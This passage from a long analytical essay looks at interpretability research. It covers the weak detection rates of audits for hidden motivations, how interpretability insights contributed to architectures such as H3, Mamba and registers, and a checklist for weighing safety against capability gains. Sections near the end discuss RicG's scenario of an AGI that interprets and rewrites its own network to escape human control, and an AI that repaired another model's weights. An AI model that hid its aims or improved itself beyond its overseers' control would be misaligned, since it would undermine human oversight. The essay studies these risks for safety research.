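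Natural language autoencoders have passed one test of this kind, but auditors without the training data found the hidden motivation at most 15% of the time. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden aim, and that the tool would detect such an aim 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls only to 0.085 ÷ 0.985, or about 8.6%. The tool is still worth using because a positive finding could be very important, but a clean result gives little reassurance. Readers of Anthropic's system cards can't judge how reassuring a clean result is unless they know how often the method finds problems that researchers planted.

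Tests with known answers can cause false confidence too. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes a Redwood Research project to build a classifier that would catch descriptions of injuries. Over several months, the researchers cut its miss rate on ordinary examples from 2.5% to 0.003%. But people using software to search for examples that would fool it still needed only 26 minutes to find one, compared with 13 minutes before the improvements. A deceptive model would be more like the people trying to fool the classifier than like the ordinary examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly warns about a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

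## What interpretability has contributed to AI capabilities

People who fear that interpretability makes AI stronger and people who dismiss the worry argue over a few examples. The best known began with a finding about how language models repeat patterns, which another team used nine months later to help design a kind of language model that needs less compute. How much the finding contributed depends on what the designers took from it and what they would have built without it.

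### Induction heads

An attention head is one of many small units in a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern already present in the text. Suppose a repair manual mentions a "Zorbik valve", and the model splits the invented name into two tokens, "Zor" and "bik". When "Zor" appears again later, the induction head makes "bik" the likely next token. The model can't have memorised the name in training, so it must be using the manual.

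This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the activations at "bik" record that "Zor" came just before. At the second "Zor", the induction head compares the current token with these records, attends mostly to the position that matches, and copies the token there into the prediction. The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. A standard transformer with one layer can't follow this procedure, because the second step needs the output of the first.

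In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, in models with two or more layers but not in one-layer models.

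The team then changed the architecture so that each position also carried some information about the token before it. With that change, the jump occurred even in one-layer models, and it occurred sooner in deeper models than before. Deleting induction heads from small models reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

Anthropic's researchers had a safety reason to care about in-context learning. A model that learns from its prompt can change its behaviour after training, when developers may no longer be testing it.

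### How H3 and Hyena used the finding

Attention lets every token draw on every earlier one. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the cost. A *state space model* avoids the comparisons by keeping a running summary of fixed size, the state x, which it updates at each token:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ

Here u is the input, y is the output, and training sets A, B and C. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives

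yₜ = CBuₜ + CABuₜ₋₁ + CA²Buₜ₋₂ + …

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and each weight depends only on how far back the input lies. This is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute for a whole text of n tokens in roughly n log n steps. n² is about 100 times as large as n log₂ n for a text of 1,024 tokens, and about 630 times as large for 8,192 tokens. The actual speedup over attention is smaller, because attention runs very efficiently on graphics chips.

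When Fu, Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (December 2022), the paper that introduced H3, state space models were still worse than transformers at predicting text. They used two tests to try to find out why. The first, based on the induction head, gives the model a string of random tokens that contains a special marker and ends with the same marker. The model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. The second, associative recall, gives the model pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then repeats one of the letters, and the model has to produce the number paired with it.

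Small models with attention scored 100% on both the induction and associative recall tests. Two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7% on induction, and 86% and 78% on associative recall. The researchers concluded that these designs were bad at remembering particular earlier tokens and at comparing tokens across a text.

They built H3 to do both. An H3 layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, as attention does. One state space model shifts the keys along by one token, so that the layer can multiply each value by the key of the token before it. A second state space model stores these products for the rest of the text. The layer then multiplies the stored products by the current query to retrieve the value whose key matches. The first step does the job of the earlier head in Anthropic's account, and the last two do the job of the induction head. H3 scored 100% on the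 induction test and 99.8% on associative recall.

H3 also did better than an older state space design on real text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. At 125 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for the older design and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6. The team trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters and reported that hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

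Hyena followed in February 2023, from an overlapping group that again cited Anthropic's work. It replaced the state space models with a more flexible kind of long convolution and used no attention. Its designers reported that it matched transformers of a few hundred million parameters with 20% less training compute and ran 100 times as fast as standard attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

Both papers credit interpretability, but that doesn't show the work depended on it. Associative recall, which measures nearly the same skill, was already an established test in 2016. Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness with that test alone, although its scores of 86% and 78% would have made the weakness look much milder than 7% did.

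Engineers could also have found the weakness by looking at a model's mistakes. In *Zoology* (2023), researchers from the same Stanford group sorted tokens by whether predicting them required recalling something from earlier in the text. The tokens that required recall accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the leading convolution-based designs. The analysis used only the models' predictions, but it came a year after H3, and the researchers already knew what to look for.

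### Whether the gains lasted

Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the post on publication norms, was not very worried about H3 later in 2023. He knew of other papers that credited interpretability for a capability advance, but he knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept its advantage as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that take advantage of more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human insight. When asked which structural changes to networks were still in use besides attention, he named skip connections, layer normalisation and better ways to encode a token's position.

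Chan did not infer that researchers should publish everything, because a single lasting advance could still matter a great deal.

His description of the record is now three years old and needs revising. In December 2023 Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, a state space model in which B and C depend on the current token, which lets the model store information selectively. They motivated this change with two artificial tests, one of which was the induction test. A small Mamba model trained on strings of 256 tokens solved that test on strings of more than a million. The full model's building block merges H3's layer with the transformer's feedforward layer. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters predicted text as well as transformers twice its size.

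Hybrids of Mamba and attention have reached commercial use, though Mamba on its own has not replaced attention. In 2024 researchers at NVIDIA trained models of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models did worse than the transformer on tasks that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers were attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. IBM's Granite 4.0 family, released in October 2025, includes models with nine Mamba layers for each attention layer.

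Hyena's largest use has been in modeling DNA rather than ordinary language. Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, has an architecture descended directly from Hyena. It has 40 billion parameters and can process a million letters of genetic code at once. Probably nobody who assessed the induction heads paper in 2022 foresaw genome design as a possible effect.

Techniques whose developers acknowledge drawing on interpretability are therefore still used in large models, but it is unclear how much interpretability contributed. Gu had published the state space model that started this line of work in 2021, before Anthropic's paper, and companies had strong commercial reasons to make long texts cheaper to process. Other research led to similar designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) is also a hybrid, but its more efficient layers come from a separate tradition, in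 which a network writes to a small memory and corrects it as it reads. The induction test probably helped the Mamba line by showing its designers what was missing, but efficient hybrids would very likely exist without it.

Interpretability also helped to explain the hybrids after engineers had built them. When AI21 Labs developed Jamba in 2024, it compared small versions of each design at labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The attention model scored 84%, pure Mamba 49% and the hybrid 91%. The Mamba model often gave answers like "Funny" instead of using the labels in its examples. AI21's researchers suggested that it lacked induction heads, and they found such heads in the hybrid's few attention layers. But they had chosen the mixture by training different versions and comparing the results.

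### Attention sinks and gates

Other cases are more directly linked to the study of internals. Many attention heads in trained transformers put most of their attention on the first token of a text, even when that token is meaningless. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named these tokens *attention sinks* in 2023. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing is relevant, and the first token is visible from every later position.

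Engineers had tried to save memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens, but the model's output collapsed as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Xiao and colleagues used the finding to solve this problem. They kept the first four tokens as well as the recent ones, and models stayed stable over texts of up to 4 million tokens. Their method ran up to 22 times as fast as the best alternative that also kept the output stable. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) have a related feature, a learned value that lets a head attend to nothing.

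Xiao and colleagues developed *StreamingLLM* by examining models' attention patterns, explaining a failure and fixing it. Their work probably brought the idea forward by very little, because others had approached it within the previous few months. In July 2023, the software engineer Evan Miller proposed changing the attention formula so that the weights need not add up to 1. A month before *StreamingLLM*, Han and colleagues released *LM-Infinite*, which also kept the opening tokens along with the recent ones.

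Researchers found the benefits of gated attention by trial and error, and studying the models' internals mostly served to explain them afterward. In 2025 Qiu, Wang and colleagues, many of them at Alibaba, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, to the attention layers of large models. The best was a simple gate on each head's output, which improved performance and made training more stable. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next. The team then looked inside the models and found that the share of attention on the first token had fallen from about 47% to about 5%, because a gate can reduce a head's output to near zero when the head has nothing to contribute. This explanation may still help researchers design later models.

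The clearest case of a lasting gain comes from image models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced odd spikes in the models' activations to patches of plain background, which the models were using as scratch space. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, for that purpose removed the spikes and made the models better at tasks such as locating objects. Meta's DINOv3, an image model with 7 billion parameters, still used registers in 2025. The spikes were visible only in the models' internals, so it is harder than in the other cases to see how engineers would have found this fix from outputs alone.

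### How much counts as interpretability

In 2023, some forum users thought interpretability had almost no effect on capabilities. In *Request* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, though he did not direct this at alignment researchers whose work has regrettable side effects. One commenter replied that alignment and capabilities work can't be cleanly separated, because successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which engineers in fields such as computer graphics depend on.

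Another commenter demanded one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency had decisively influenced, and said transparency had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone suggested Hyena, if it worked as well as described in its paper. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dan H wrote that transparency "hasn't affected general capabilities" so far, and took this as evidence of differential progress.

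Christopher Potts of Stanford University takes nearly the opposite view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He considers it unfair to say that interpretability has not improved models, and thinks one could compile a very long list of cases where it has. His short list includes H3, registers and a 2013 result by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who developed a way to visualise what each layer of an image network responds to. The visualisations revealed faults in the leading network's early layers. Zeiler and Fergus fixed these by making the filters smaller and moving them in shorter steps, and their network set a new record on ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark.

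That seems to meet the commenter's challenge, which came ten years later. It also fits Chan's doubts about permanence, because much deeper networks overtook the design within about a year. The claim of "pretty much zero" was too strong even in 2023, and the later history of Mamba and registers makes it harder to defend. Someone could still argue that no known case was decisive for the strongest language models, but outsiders can't check this for closed models, whose developers rarely publish their architectures.

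Potts's larger claim is that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he supports it partly by counting almost any such analysis as interpretability. One of his examples is position encoding. Early transformers gave every position a fixed label, and he says that careful study of the models and their learned representations led to schemes that let models handle today's very long texts. Chan thought position encoding was one of the few changes that had lasted, so if Potts is right about its origin, Chan's own list includes a contribution from interpretability. But rotary embeddings, the most widely used of the newer schemes, began with a mathematical requirement that the match between two tokens should depend on the distance between them. Their inventors could see that this would be useful without examining the inside of a trained network.

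The Chinchilla paper, which Mckernon and Shovelain used to show how a general insight can spread, is an even harder fit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their methods was to fit a formula for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

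E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model or the amount of text grows. The researchers concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in equal proportion, and that the largest models of the time had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same amount of compute, and beat Gopher on almost every task.

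The Chinchilla formula doesn't describe what happens between input and output, so Chinchilla counts as interpretability only if the field is defined as broadly as Potts's phrase about how networks "learn and behave". That definition makes his claim almost automatically true, since few engineers improve a system without analysing it. It also gives researchers little help in choosing a project, because it includes work such as measuring error rates, which nobody in this debate proposes that safety researchers avoid.

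Potts is much less impressed by the field's record on safety. He says interpretability has not come close to making AI safer, and that the safety gains so far seem to come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed this in its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and a better system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis. Potts wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic reported using written explanations of activations in its pre-release audits.

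He thinks interpretability has so far produced many gains for capabilities and almost none for safety, which is uncomfortable for people who defend it as safety research. He advises the field to achieve more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety", and doesn't see the past record as a reason to hold back. If researchers follow that advice, capability gains will become a goal rather than a side effect, and the past record will be a poor guide to the new work.

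### Measuring the safety-capabilities balance

This history is useful to researchers mainly if it helps predict which future work will advance capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a way to sort research beforehand. Its starting point is that more capable models often score better on safety tests too. A researcher who reports a better safety score may therefore have only built a more capable model, and greater capability can either help or harm safety.

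Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and detects 60% of the inputs it was never designed to handle. One method raises the detection rate to 70% without changing accuracy on ordinary questions. Another also raises detection to 70%, but it increases ordinary accuracy to 88%. Only the first method clearly improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the safety-capabilities balance, because the second method's gain in detection might come from a general improvement that other companies would have produced anyway. They ask safety researchers to measure both figures and, as an extra precaution, to prefer methods that leave general capabilities unchanged.

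They apply the same reasoning to goals. Truthfulness, as a safety goal, combines accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty instead. Training a model on users' preferences also mixes safety with capabilities, since users prefer smarter models.

For work that one can't reduce to two numbers, Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a checklist of 15 questions. Numbers 9 to 14 concern the balance:

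- Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than general capabilities.
- Question 10 asks the researchers to argue against themselves and name a way in which the work could hasten capabilities or catastrophe.
- Question 11 asks whether it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- Question 12 asks whether it helps research towards general goals, such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or self-improvement.
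- Question 13 asks whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the same skill in people.
- Question 14 asks whether the safety gain comes along with, or because of, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI.

The paper includes five completed examples, some with frank answers. According to the one for a set of text adventures that test moral behaviour, the researchers had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text more efficiently. They judged the effect minor because other tools already offered similar speed. The example for a method of detecting hidden triggers in networks includes a warning that reliable detection could make armies trust AI more.

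But all five examples describe work that Hendrycks and Mazeika consider beneficial, and two concern papers that Hendrycks led. The examples show how to complete the checklist, but not that doing so would ever lead a researcher to reject a project.

### The checklist in use

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), an interpretability paper whose team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, soon put it to use. The team studied directions in a model's activations that represent concepts such as honesty or power-seeking. They show the model contrasting prompts, take the differences between the resulting activations, and find the main direction along which these differences vary. They can then use that direction as a probe or for steering.

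In answer to question 9, Zou and colleagues wrote that the work mainly improves transparency and control. They argued that it doesn't improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. They left questions 13 and 14 unticked. Under question 10, they warned that people might worry less about deceptive AI, and that this false confidence might lead developers or countries to race harder. They did not mention that engineers might learn something useful from their methods.

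The most prominent result in "Representation Engineering" is a difficult case for question 9. The paper's method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's own analysis, a gain in truthfulness may be partly a gain in accuracy. The paper also tries its reading method on general question-answering tests that capabilities researchers use all the time, such as ARC and RACE. A strict reviewer could object on either ground. In its defence, the method probably adds no knowledge and only brings out answers that the model already represented internally, but that distinction may not matter much to a customer who wants correct answers.

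In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, again including Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined how common this problem is. They collected many language models' scores on standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This single capabilities score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then checked how closely models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with their capabilities scores.

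Scores on several safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability. TruthfulQA had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, so a company could steadily raise its score just by training larger models. The researchers call presenting such gains as progress on safety *safetywashing*. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and for resistance to deliberate attacks, had little or no positive relationship with capability. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models were clearly less safe.

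These correlations describe differences between models, so they can't show how a particular method changes one model. A technique could raise TruthfulQA scores by making a model more honest, even though existing models' scores differ mostly because of what the models know. But the study shows that a better score on such a test isn't enough to establish that a model became more honest rather than more capable. Researchers would also have to report a capabilities measure for the same model before and after the change, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked two years earlier.

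### Whether the checklist would have flagged induction heads

Measuring a model's capabilities before and after the research would have missed most of the induction heads paper's effect. The researchers studied how existing models work, and explaining a model doesn't make it more capable. The effect came later, when other people used the explanation to build something. Even the commenter who saw "pretty much zero" externalities and wanted to separate safety from capabilities by measurement accepted that this doesn't work for conceptual analysis.

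One result in the paper could have triggered a warning before publication. When Anthropic's researchers altered the architecture so that each position carried information about the previous token, in-context learning appeared earlier in training, and it also appeared in models that otherwise lacked it. They made the change to test an explanation, but they could see from the results that it also slightly improved the design.

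The written questions work better. Their answers in the table are plausible for the induction heads paper and for the study of clock arithmetic, which Mckernon and Shovelain considered fairly safe.

| Question | Induction heads | Clock arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Why does it help safety more? | It explains how behaviour can change after training, but supplies no safeguard | It offers capabilities engineers little, so even a small safety benefit might be enough |
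| 10. How could it do harm? | Engineers could build the mechanism into a cheaper architecture | An account of sudden learning might suggest faster training |
| 11. Usual capabilities tasks? | Arguably: it concerns the prediction of text | No |
| 12. General goals? | Yes: prediction and efficiency | Probably not |
| 13. Linked to ability in people? | Probably: ability tests often ask people to continue patterns | Yes: arithmetic improves with schooling |
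| 14. Safety through the study of AI? | Yes | Yes |

The checklist would have flagged the paper on induction heads, mainly because of question 12. Question 14 flags nearly all interpretability research, because the field studies AI. Question 13 wrongly flags the paper on clock arithmetic, because schooling predicts arithmetic skill in people, but a network that can only add is not dangerous. A reviewer who only counted flagged questions would therefore judge the two papers to be more similar in risk than they are.

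Hindsight also makes the exercise too easy. The answer to question 10 describes H3, which nobody had built in March 2022. A reviewer at the time might have written only something vaguer about better architectures, and could have written the same about many papers that led to nothing. Nanda singled out the induction heads paper as one that could give engineers a usable idea, but he said so after H3 had appeared. A fairer test would give old interpretability papers to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, then compare their warnings with the papers that capabilities researchers later built on.

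The evidence so far suggests that people can predict only roughly how much a piece of interpretability research will help capabilities. They can tell that an explanation of a general ability, such as learning from a prompt, is more likely to help engineers than an explanation of one small network's arithmetic. That is enough to reject the strictest form of the proportionality argument, which holds that no project has a better ratio than another. Estimating the size of the effect is much harder. To do so for H3 in 2022, a reviewer would have had to predict that H3 itself would be little used, that a successor would end up in commercial models, and that another branch of the work would be used to generate DNA sequences.

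## Whether tools made for people can be kept from helping AI improve itself

The engineers who built H3 read about a model's internals and then did the design work themselves. An AI system that could do both the reading and the design would not need the engineers. Mckernon and Shovelain prefer human-legible tools for this reason, but that preference gives no protection if AI systems can use the same tools.

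### RicG's warning

In *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (May 2023), RicG, a forum author fairly new to AI alignment, described how such a system might escape human control. If an AGI became good enough at interpretability to work out which algorithms its network had learned, it could write them as ordinary code, replace parts of the network with that code, and then improve the code. Each improvement would take thought but no new training run. RicG says the AI would need only its weights and "pen and paper", so it could become much more capable without more chips or data.

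This would also remove one reason for an AI to hold back from improving itself. An AI that trains a successor can't be sure the successor will share its goals. RicG thinks an AI that edited its own code could avoid that problem.

RicG did not expect any of this soon, because an AGI would probably become powerful in other ways first and might then need a couple of years of research to understand itself. RicG had withdrawn an earlier version of the essay after a reader warned that it might give somebody the idea, but posted it again when OpenAI published a study in which GPT-4 explained neurons in GPT-2. Even then, RicG thought automating interpretability was good for the time being.

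### Testing the assumptions

RicG lists eight assumptions, and they differ a great deal in how well they hold up:

1. **New abilities outrun alignment.** RicG expects a more capable AI to find options that its safety training never covered. Seth Herd, another forum user, replied that an AI with good goals should keep them while it refines its algorithms. Nobody has a self-rewriting AI on which to test either prediction.
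2. **Improvements can feed on themselves.** RicG writes this as k > 1, presumably meaning that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. If k were 0.5, a first gain would grow to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 such gains and then stop. If k were 1.1, the gain 20 rounds later would be nearly seven times the first. Nobody knows k for this process.
3. **Designed intelligence can go much further than deep learning.** Evolution never made bones out of steel, because no series of small useful steps leads there, and RicG suspects that training misses good algorithms for the same reason. But people have designed algorithms for decades, and RicG admits that nothing hand-coded comes close to GPT-2.
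4. **The algorithms would run efficiently on near-future hardware.** RicG calls this "maybe my shakiest hypothesis", because graphics chips are already very good at the matrix multiplication that networks use.
5. **Networks can become algorithms.** This is trivially true, since a network is already a very long formula. RicG's argument needs a much shorter version, which researchers have for clock arithmetic but not for a whole language model.
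6. **Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.** This is clearly true for people, but recent experiments make it less certain for AI systems.
7. **Understanding one AI would teach people little about aligning it.** One reader thought it would at least help them detect bad goals. RicG replied that networks probably don't store goals as explicit statements, and hoped to be wrong. Anthropic's auditors have since identified a planted motivation from a model's activations, but only in a minority of attempts.
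8. **Powerful AGI will spread before anyone solves interpretability or alignment.** This is a forecast, and so far nobody has solved either.

The argument requires the AI to turn only part of its network into code. RicG thinks the AI could rewrite just the parts responsible for general reasoning and leave the others as they are.

Most of the discussion concerned efficiency. RicG gave the example of the network that learned clock arithmetic. It uses large matrices to do what a programmer could write in about three lines of assembly code, the language closest to a chip's own instructions. A hobby project from October 2026 shows the same inefficiency. Drew Breunig built a working imitation of a Nintendo console's processor into the weights of a language model (Willison, 2026). It can play Super Mario Bros, but very slowly.

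Herd, who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades, thought arithmetic was an unrepresentative example. A person planning a trip may use a search procedure that would fit into a short program. But the search works only because the person has good estimates of which options are promising, and Herd saw no way to compress those estimates much. Networks can also keep learning, unlike a fixed algorithm. In the exchange with RicG, Herd cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and arithmetic are easy for computers, but vision and walking, which are easy for people, are hard for them. He concluded that self-interpretation adds one more route to self-improvement and is a minor concern compared with others.

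RicG answered that any search procedure a network has learned is probably far worse than ordinary code. This may be right, but an AI can benefit from ordinary code without understanding itself. Today's language models can already write and run a program when they need arithmetic or a search, so they can get much of the benefit without replacing any part of their own network.

Another reader doubted that a network could interpret itself, because representing everything in a network would take a larger one. RicG replied that networks seem to have separable parts, such as induction heads, that an AI could study one at a time. This reply is convincing but limited, because it doesn't establish how well an AI can interpret a network of its own size.

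### How one model explains another

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) prompted RicG to repost the essay. In that study, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to automate a job that people had done by hand, looking at the texts that activate a neuron and guessing what they have in common.

Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 is active on the words "snow", "frost" and "sledge". The method has three steps:

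1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "winter weather".
2. GPT-4 receives only that explanation and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The researchers call this simulation.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The score is mainly their correlation, so 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

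A more demanding test checks whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much GPT-2's predictions change. They then replace the real activations with the neuron's average and measure the change again. The score is

1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activations)

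If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.10, the score is 0.8. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that this test was too resource-intensive to use widely, so the team relied mostly on correlation.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 1 in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

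Some of the difficulty came from choosing to explain neurons. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. When the researchers searched for directions that were easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718. An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even among the best-rated 0.6% of neurons, a neuron activated only 64% of the time when its explanation implied that it would. When the auditors intervened on the neurons, they found little to no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

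In the study, explanations improved slowly as the explaining model grew, but they became much worse as the model being explained grew. If the usual estimate of GPT-4's size is right, it had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that it explained. These results matter for RicG's scenario because an AI that studies itself is no larger than the model it has to explain.

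OpenAI presented its method for labeling neurons as part of a plan to automate alignment research, and hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses as human interpretability researchers do.

### Agents that run the experiments

The first systems of that kind appeared soon afterwards. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, is an agent built on a version of GPT-4 that can read images. When a user asks what a neuron in an image model responds to, MAIA chooses, generates or edits test images, checks the neuron's activations and decides what to try next. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to human-written ones in a test on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions the researchers knew.

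By 2026 agents could choose among many of the methods described earlier, including probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching, but some still had little freedom. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) prints the instructions for an agent that coordinates two others, one that extracts features with a sparse autoencoder and one that explains them. The instructions forbid the coordinating agent to invent new tasks, so the system's designers still decide what the research is for.

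These agents are hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gave an agent components of a model to explain and let it design its own experiments. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation.

Better tools for reading activations have not yet improved interpretability agents much. LatentQA was one of the first systems to answer questions about a model's activations in plain English. Activation oracles, trained on about a million examples, extended the method to a wider range of questions. Predictive concept decoders first reduce the activations to 16 active concepts, so that a person can trace an answer back to those concepts. But the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gains. Some agents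 ignore a model's internals and only test its behaviour.

People can also ask a model about itself directly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a conversation in which the model works out what the user already knows and teaches them about itself. They hope people will learn concepts that only the model has. But the method depends on a cooperative model, and they say it is less suited to high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive.

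Models may still have some advantage in explaining themselves. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to explain their own computations did better than other models trained to explain them. If that result generalizes, a rule against self-study would make some safety tools less accurate. It would also suggest that RicG's scenario is easier than the size comparison implies, because a model's better access to its own workings might partly make up for its lack of a size advantage.

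### A doctor who can correct the model

In January 2026 Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposed, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, using these agents to give people more control. He imagines a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for the reason behind it. The system looks inside the model and explains the answer in medical terms. It might report that the model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows the patient belongs to a group for which this assumption fails, and says so.

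An AI agent then carries out the correction, so the doctor doesn't need to understand neural networks. The agent turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model, finds the components responsible, compares several ways to edit them, applies the best edit permanently and checks for side effects. Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch mistakes, so an explanation fails if it persuades people to trust a wrong answer.

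The agenda is a plan with eight research questions, not a finished system. One of its examples shows why permanent edits are risky. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agenda treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis and proposes steering the model away from its mistake. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal. If a doctor made that correction permanent, it could endanger later patients with the same symptoms.

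Barez says the primary applications of his work are in AI safety, but a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable. He expects the system to improve as experts use it more, without retraining. That is close to the process RicG fears, except that a person decides what counts as a mistake.

### AI systems that read what people cannot

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes an AI system that made a similar repair without an expert to point out the fault. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and a Python environment for examining and changing them. The Chinese technology site IT Home gives the detailed results in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

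The small model often repeated itself on mathematics questions, and 85 of its first 96 answers reached the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two of the model's layers were adding to its activations. It weakened that direction by editing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. Astra did no gradient-based training, and it could test its ideas in at most 50 rounds of running the model on practice problems.

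| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Astra removed a fault that had stopped the model from finishing its answers, and almost certainly did not teach it mathematics. When the researchers tried the same thing with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Inc. Russia also notes that the successful session took about 20 hours, which is fast for research but not an intelligence explosion.

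The experiment supports part of RicG's warning, because an AI found a fault in a network's internals and repaired it by editing the weights directly, without retraining the network. Self-improvement could therefore proceed even if RicG's shakiest assumption, that a network can be turned into an efficient algorithm, is false. The gains from this method may also run out sooner, because a model has only so many faults of this kind.

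This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to protect people by choosing the right kind of tool, because Astra worked from raw weights, which nobody designed for people or AI systems to read. In another test, Astra worked out from a network's weights that the network had been trained to play Pong. Willison then repeated one of the paper's examples with a much smaller open model on his laptop, so other systems besides the strongest have this ability.

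Astra still had the advantage of being thousands of times larger than the models it repaired, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Barez, who was not involved, thought it likely that Astra could repair them only because it had learned from people's earlier experiments. If he is right, interpretability research helped Astra through its training data, and published papers may be as useful to such a system as any tool.

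### Tools made for AI systems on purpose

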